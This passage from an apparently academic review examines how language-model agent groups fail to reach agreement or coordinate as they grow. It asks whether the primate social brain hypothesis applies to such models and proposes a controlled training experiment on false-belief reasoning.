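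Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurements on six models and traced the limit to how they handle a long list. All six detected a large majority at any group size, but some became worse at following a small one as the list grew. When Itkin added the totals to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. GPT-4o could also identify the more common opinion when asked to, however long the list was. It therefore seems that GPT-4o could find the majority but didn't do so reliably when asked for its own choice. This resembles the failure of the models that identified Mary as unaware of the mould but didn't use that to predict what she would do.

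The evidence on totals counts against the group-size prediction, because one extra sentence removed the limit without changing the model. Itkin didn't check whether adding a different sentence would have had the same effect.

He also reports that three newer models have no limit at all, but he uses a looser definition, which requires only that β stay above 1. That is enough for a lasting majority but not for unanimity. For one of the three, DeepSeek, β stayed at about 1.9. At that value, about 97% of the agents would settle on one opinion in a group of any size, but by De Marzo's rule, full agreement would become impractical beyond about 45 agents. DeepSeek therefore has a limit only if the group must be unanimous.

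### Limits that come from the way agents communicate

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied whether gossip can discourage selfishness. They first simulated agents that follow fixed rules. An agent whose partner treated it badly told four others, chosen at random. When the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. Replacing gossip with a public record kept the share of decisions made with relevant information near 93% and preserved the effect on behaviour, although the agents responded to information exactly as before.

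The population at which gossip fails was proportional to

number of agents told × how long they remember

Neither quantity measures how well an agent understands others. Wu and Xiao found a similar problem with language models. Gossip led to ten punishments in a group of eight, but it reached none of 945 decisions in a group of 64.

A public record does for these agents what job titles and uniforms do for people. How agents communicate matters in other experiments too. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports that open models mostly failed to reach consensus unless they could communicate with the whole group. For most of them, local messages worked only as well as choosing at random, or worse. According to *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), whether a group settles on the truth depends largely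 on two quantities that researchers can measure on a single agent before forming the group.

Groups have also struggled with tasks that involve more than a vote. In *AgentsNet* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash's success on five coordination tasks, including choosing a leader, fell to nearly zero in networks of 100 agents. *Silo-Bench* (2026) found that the models it tested were largely unable to coordinate in groups of 50 or 100. However, Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's use of tens of thousands of agents to prove a long-standing theorem about the Navier-Stokes problem. Large groups may succeed when the work doesn't require every agent to keep track of every other.

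If capacity set the limit, larger models should lose less as groups grow. The evidence for this is poor. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measured how efficiently agents worked together in groups of ten and twenty:

| Model | Efficiency per agent, ten agents | Efficiency per agent, twenty agents |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 44.6% | 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 95.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 30.3% |

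The smaller o3-mini did better than o3 at both group sizes, and both models lost more than half their efficiency when the group doubled. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) also found that open models didn't improve steadily with parameter count, and suggests that later training, reasoning and use of communication matter too. So De Marzo's early link between capability and group size doesn't seem to extend to coordination in general.

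### Where the analogy breaks down

McNally and colleagues note that the human brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's oxygen and 25% of its glucose. A larger language model also costs more to run, but the developer pays for it and chooses its size before training starts. Social tasks could make networks grow in McNally's simulation, but they can't make a language model grow, however demanding they are. Even if larger models had much better theory of mind, this wouldn't suggest that social demands had made them large.

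Language models also haven't gone through selection for living in groups. Most of their training rewards predicting text, and most models never need a companion's help to get through it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that existing groups of agents lack some features of a society, such as lasting interactions and goals that members can pursue against each other's interests. In Jha's teams, for example, the members were copies of one model with one shared reward, whereas a baboon's companions are also its rivals.

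The most important difference may be that models learn from text written by people who already understand each other. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* lists three features of language that might teach a learner about minds: verbs such as "think", conversational exchanges, and certain sentence structures. A small model could learn a good deal from these without any social life, and its success wouldn't count against the idea that primates needed large brains to understand each other. A larger model might do better just because it learns more from the same text. Comparisons of model size alone are therefore weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is right for primates.

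### Varying social demand and nothing else

An experiment could test the prediction about social training more directly by varying social demand while keeping parameter count and the amount of training data fixed. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* found that false-belief scores depend on both. A model with about 7 billion parameters would be a sensible choice, since the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed near chance.

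Identical copies of this model would each train on one of three games. In every game, objects move between containers, and someone later has to fetch one of the objects.

| Game | What happens | What a good player keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| Divided knowledge | Only some teammates see each move, and each message has a small cost | Where things are and which teammates are out of date |
| Common knowledge | The whole team sees every move and has to divide up the fetching | Where things are and who is doing what |
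| Outdated files | A player works alone with several lists of locations, and each correction has a small cost | Where things are and which lists are out of date |

The message cost rewards an agent for telling only the teammates who missed a move. The game with files poses the same problem but, like the false-photograph test, involves no minds. All three games would need to be equally hard and use the same number of training tokens. Each should also have several training runs, because chance differences between runs can look like effects. Jha and colleagues ran each of their conditions only once.

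After training, every copy would take new false-belief stories, true-belief controls and photograph questions. If social demand produces theory of mind, training with divided knowledge should improve the belief scores more than either of the other games. If the files help just as much, the improvement comes from practice with outdated information, which would fit the general mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen. If common knowledge helps just as much, any kind of teamwork may be enough. If the copies improve only at their own games, they have learned to play them but have learned nothing more general about beliefs.

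The stories would have to include some that a simple rule can't solve. An agent could do well in the game with divided knowledge by following the rule "tell anyone who was out of the room", and the same rule would pass the Sally-Anne test. The rule would fail when Tom phones Ines to tell her where the key is, or when Ines shakes the box and hears nothing. Researchers should also report true-belief and false-belief scores separately, in case the training only teaches the model that people's beliefs are usually out of date.

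Varying the number of teammates while keeping the total amount of training the same would bring the experiment closer to the original hypothesis. Repeating it with larger models, to see whether they benefit more from larger teams, would also do this.

All the copies would still have learned about people from ordinary text before the games began. This wouldn't bias the comparison, but it might leave little room for improvement. A more expensive version would therefore vary the training text. One model would train mainly on conversation and another on the same amount of text with little conversation, much as *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* proposes. The second model might do badly just because the word "thinks" was rare in its training text, so the test passages should avoid the word and end with what a character goes to get.
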